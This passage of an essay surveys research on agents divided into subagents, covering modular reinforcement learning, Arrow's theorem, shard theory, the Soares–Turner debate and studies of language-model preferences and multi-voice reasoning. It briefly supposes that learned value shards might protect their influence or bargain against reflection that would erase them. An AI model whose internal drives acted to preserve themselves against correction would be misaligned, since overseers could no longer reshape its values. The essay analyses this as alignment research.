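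Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment, a population with the modular design grows faster in the long run, even if the design saves no energy. In a fluctuating environment, the unitary design may respond more precisely to changes but use more energy. The modular design still grows faster if its precision is above a critical level. In this case conflict does alter behaviour, and the population benefits from the variety. If the environment changes undetectably, a population in which everyone takes the action that used to be best suffers more than one in which some agents already do something else.

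Some earlier evolutionary models, including one by Dasgupta and Maskin from 2005, treat today's internal conflicts as remnants of past environments. In Bisin and Iantchev's model, the conflict is permanent. The modules could integrate further, but selection disfavors this in sufficiently advanced organisms.

This variety protects a lineage, but it doesn't help an individual that takes the wrong action because its advisers disagree. The protection against damage does help individuals, but it doesn't require parts with different goals. Both advisers have the same job, and they disagree because at least one of them is faulty. An engineer could get much the same protection by taking a majority vote among three copies of one module.

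### One learner for each need

Simulations allow a more direct comparison, because an experimenter can build the same agent in divided and unified forms. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) did this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Their agent moves around a grid and has to maintain four internal levels, as an animal maintains its water and blood sugar. Each level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5, and drops by 0.004 at every step. The resources that raise the levels are concentrated in four different places, so an agent that stays beside one lets the other levels run down.

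The unified agent was a single learner with one reward, calculated from all four levels. The divided agent had four learners, each rewarded only for its own level. The divided agent added up the four learners' estimates of how good each possible move was and took the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues found the weight on future rewards that worked best for the unified agent, then used the same weight for the divided agent.

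Learners of this type normally begin with a period of random moves, because otherwise they may settle on a poor habit before they find a better one. The single learner did better when this period was longer. With almost no random moves, the divided agent did as well as the best single learners or better. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because the learners make each other explore. When one learner prevails and the agent heads for that learner's resource, the other three end up in places they would not have chosen.

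In a second test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels halfway through the run at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The single learner then controlled the other three levels less well and did not clearly recover, while the divided agent kept them steady.

Part of this second result may come from the reward formula. The single learner earned its reward by reducing the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four deviations. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its target, and 15⁴ is 50,625, which is far larger than the other terms in the sum. If the other levels are on target, cutting one deviation from 1 to 0.9 normally earns 0.19. With one level stuck at 20, the same improvement earns less than 0.001. The single learner therefore got almost no reward for correcting the other levels, whereas the separate learners' rewards stayed the same. A single learner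 that simply added up the four separate rewards would not have had this problem, so the test does not isolate the benefit of division. The exploration result is better evidence because it does not depend on the stuck level.

A longer study from the same project, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compares divided and unified agents in various environments. It reports that divided agents explored without imposed randomness, coped better with changing environments, and scaled well as the number of conflicting needs grew. It attributes the last two advantages to the exploration and to more efficient internal representations. Both help an agent with limited experience and a limited network.

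*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the subagents in this work as competing when the agent selects an action. In the 2022 experiments, that competition consisted of adding four numbers for each move. No learner could block a move, make an offer, or adjust its estimate to get better terms from the others.

### Adding up the parts' estimates

The divided agent adds its four subagents' estimates with equal weights, which resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum. Whether this makes it a single maximiser depends on how the subagents learn, as Russell and Zimdars (2003) showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their design, each subagent has its own reward and learns a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward it expects if the agent takes that action now. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and chooses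 the action with the highest sum.

A subagent can learn Q-values with Sarsa, based on what the whole agent goes on to do, or with Q-learning, which treats all later choices as the best ones for that subagent.

Suppose the novelist decides on Friday whether to spend Saturday at home or in a cottage. At home she will split the day, which is worth 6 to the writer and 6 to the idler. At the cottage she can only write all day, which is worth 10 to the writer and 0 to the idler, or rest all day, which is worth 0 to the writer and 10 to the idler. The two cottage options tie, and she always breaks the tie by writing.

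| Method | Place | Writer's Q-value | Idler's Q-value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Cottage | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Q-learning | Home | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Sarsa | Cottage | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sarsa | Home | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Under Q-learning, each subagent expects to control what the agent does at the cottage. The novelist goes there and gets a total of 10 instead of 12. Under Sarsa, the idler has learned that it will get no rest there, so the novelist stays at home. Russell and Zimdars prove that the agent reaches the best overall policy if every subagent uses Sarsa, but may not if they use Q-learning.

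They also prefer having subagents report Q-values to having them only recommend actions. If the writer recommended writing and the idler recommended resting, the arbitrator would never learn that splitting the day is a good second choice for both. In some cases, each subagent can ignore much of the agent's situation and still learn correct values. The agent then saves computation by dividing the estimation among subagents, but still chooses as one maximiser with fixed weights would.

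Dulberg and colleagues' four learners used Q-learning, which can lead the whole agent to choose badly because each learner can be wrong about who will control later moves. They still beat the single learner over 30,000 steps, so in practice faster learning can matter more than this theoretical flaw. The flaw was also fairly harmless in their setting, because each step of delay halved the value of a reward, and a reward five steps away counted for only a thirty-second of its full value. In tasks that need longer plans, the same division could do more harm.

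### Parts without a common scale

The sum makes sense only if all the subagents measure reward in the same unit. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that many real problems involve subagents with different and possibly conflicting goals, with no known common unit. This is especially likely when programmers write part of an agent's behaviour by hand and leave it to learn the rest. They use social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, to show that the usual methods of arbitration are then subject to an impossibility result.

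The underlying result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem. Suppose a group has at least three options and knows only how each member ranks them. Arrow showed that no method of turning those rankings into a consistent group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
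- No single member always gets its way.

Majority voting, for example, can go round in a circle. Give the novelist a third subagent, a socialiser, and let her choose between writing, resting and visiting a friend:

| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Write | Rest | Visit |
| Idler | Rest | Visit | Write |
| Socialiser | Visit | Write | Rest |

Writing beats resting, resting beats visiting, and visiting beats writing, each by two votes to one. An agent that followed these majorities would be open to a money pump. The theorem does not apply to Russell and Zimdars's method because their arbitrator uses the sizes of the Q-values, not just the rankings.

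Bhat and colleagues propose arbitrating between subagents by scheduling them, which avoids comparing their preferences. Someone decides when each subagent will be in charge, which makes the trade-offs between them explicit. They built a programming language, A2BL, around this and related ideas. But a schedule can miss good compromises. For example, if the writer and the idler take charge on alternate days, they never split a day, although both would gain from doing so.

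The problem of units also arises when different programmers write an agent's modules. One might give a reward of 1 for reaching food, and another a penalty of 1,000 for touching a wall. The sum would then mostly reflect the second programmer's choice of numbers. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents that add up their modules' rewards perform worse when the scales don't match. As a remedy, it tests an arbitrator that uses Q-learning to decide which module to obey, and the resulting agent did not suffer the same loss. But the arbitrator needs a reward of its own to learn from, so the agent as a whole again pursues a single quantity, and the modules are only options for pursuing it.

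### Values learned in pieces

In all these designs, somebody chose the parts. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, in which learning produces the parts without a designer. A shard is a set of computations that past rewards have strengthened and that certain situations activate. For example, when a baby drinks juice and enjoys it, its brain reinforces whatever led it to the juice, and the baby gradually acquires a shard that steers it towards juice when juice is nearby. Other rewards create other shards, and on this account a person's values consist of many such shards.

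Shard theory fits the argument from limited computation well. Learning to reach for juice is much easier than learning a utility function over every possible future, so the simple habit forms first. Although Pope and Turner wrote of shards bidding for plans, which sounds like an internal market, they thought that most shards optimise only as a thermostat or a bacterium does. Such a shard is closer to Minsky's Builder than to a party that could weigh an offer, at least until the mind around it can plan and reflect.

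Nate Soares addressed the theory later that year in a reply to Turner's outline of how to train an AI system that values diamonds. In the outline, training gives the system a diamond shard, which protects its own influence as the system becomes more capable. Soares doubted that training would produce the shard its designer intended. He also thought that what survives when a mind reflects on its conflicting drives depends on details of that mind that designers do not control.

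Soares's objection is compatible with a mind that starts out divided into shards. The dispute is over what happens to the shards later, and it resembles the one between Wentworth and Ngo. Shards that can foresee that reflection might erase them have a reason to bargain over how it proceeds, but if shards are more like thermostats, they cannot bargain and reflection will proceed regardless. Shard theory describes how shards arise but not how soon, if ever, they acquire the abilities that bargaining requires.

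### Consistent answers from language models

Evidence from trained systems could help to show whether competence makes an agent more unified. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether one utility function could account for each language model's stated preferences across many scenarios. More capable models had more coherent preferences. The paper concludes that these models have value systems which nobody programmed and which developers may need to examine and change directly.

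Taken at face value, this favours the view that competence removes conflict. But a more capable model also misreads fewer questions and contradicts itself less often by accident. The inconsistent answers of weaker models may be mostly noise. If so, those models had no rival parts, and the improvement does not reflect a merger.

The stronger models may have subagents even if a single utility function fits their choices well. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a committee that has agreed on fixed weights makes the same choices as a single maximiser, so consistent choices are equally good evidence for both.

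A committee with vetoes should behave differently, but a questionnaire that forces a choice can hide the difference. A model that does not rank pepperoni against mushroom might name each about half the time, just as a model that values them equally would. If a penny were added to one option, only the model that values them equally should choose that option nearly every time. Coherent answers on a test without such small improvements therefore provide little evidence about whether the gaps in a model's preferences have closed.

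A model's stated preferences also differ from what it does when it has a task to complete. It could answer separate questions about its priorities consistently and still shift between those priorities during a long task.

### Several voices in one chain of thought

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) appears to support division. It proposes that models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reason better because they learn to imitate a conversation between several perspectives.

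Two training experiments support the claim. In one, researchers rewarded models only for reasoning accurately, and the models became more conversational. In the other, they first trained some models on conversational examples and others on reasoning written as a monologue, and the models that started with conversation then improved substantially faster. The second experiment is stronger evidence that conversation helps, because the researchers varied the style of reasoning directly.

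The result does not show which feature of conversation helps. The benefit might come from having several perspectives, or from the questions, objections and corrections that a conversation contains, which a single voice could also produce. One could test this by training a model on monologues with just as much questioning and correction. If it improved as fast as a model trained on conversations, the benefit would come from checking one's work rather than from the number of perspectives.

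These results are compatible with those in *Utility Engineering*. That paper measures which outcomes a model says it prefers, while these results concern how a model works out an answer. A language model could reason in several voices and still have stable preferences, just as the directors of a company can argue over every decision and still follow a consistent policy.

The voices also lack the separate rewards that a bargain requires, because during training a single reward for a correct answer strengthens or weakens the whole chain of thought. When one voice gives way because another has found an error, they have pooled information without trading anything. In this respect they resemble Bisin and Iantchev's advisers more than the writer and the idler. One could model the voices as subagents in Lee, Kondor and Ngo's sense by treating each as a probability distribution over answers, but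 this would not show that the network contains separate processes with separate goals. The language-model market in *Economy of Minds* does contain separate subagents that trade, but only because its designers built it that way.

Evidence of bargaining would have to show that a part's influence depends on what it gets if the parts fail to agree, as the idler's influence did when a wasted day became worth more to it. A single maximiser would not change its plan for that reason, because it never intended to waste the day. An investigator could run a similar test on a trained model by changing only what happens if the model reaches no decision. A shift in the model's choices would not be conclusive, since the model might have taken the change as a hint about what the investigator wanted. The shift would be stronger evidence if the investigator could also find the separate parts inside the network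 and show that weakening one of them moved the choice in the direction bargaining theory predicts.
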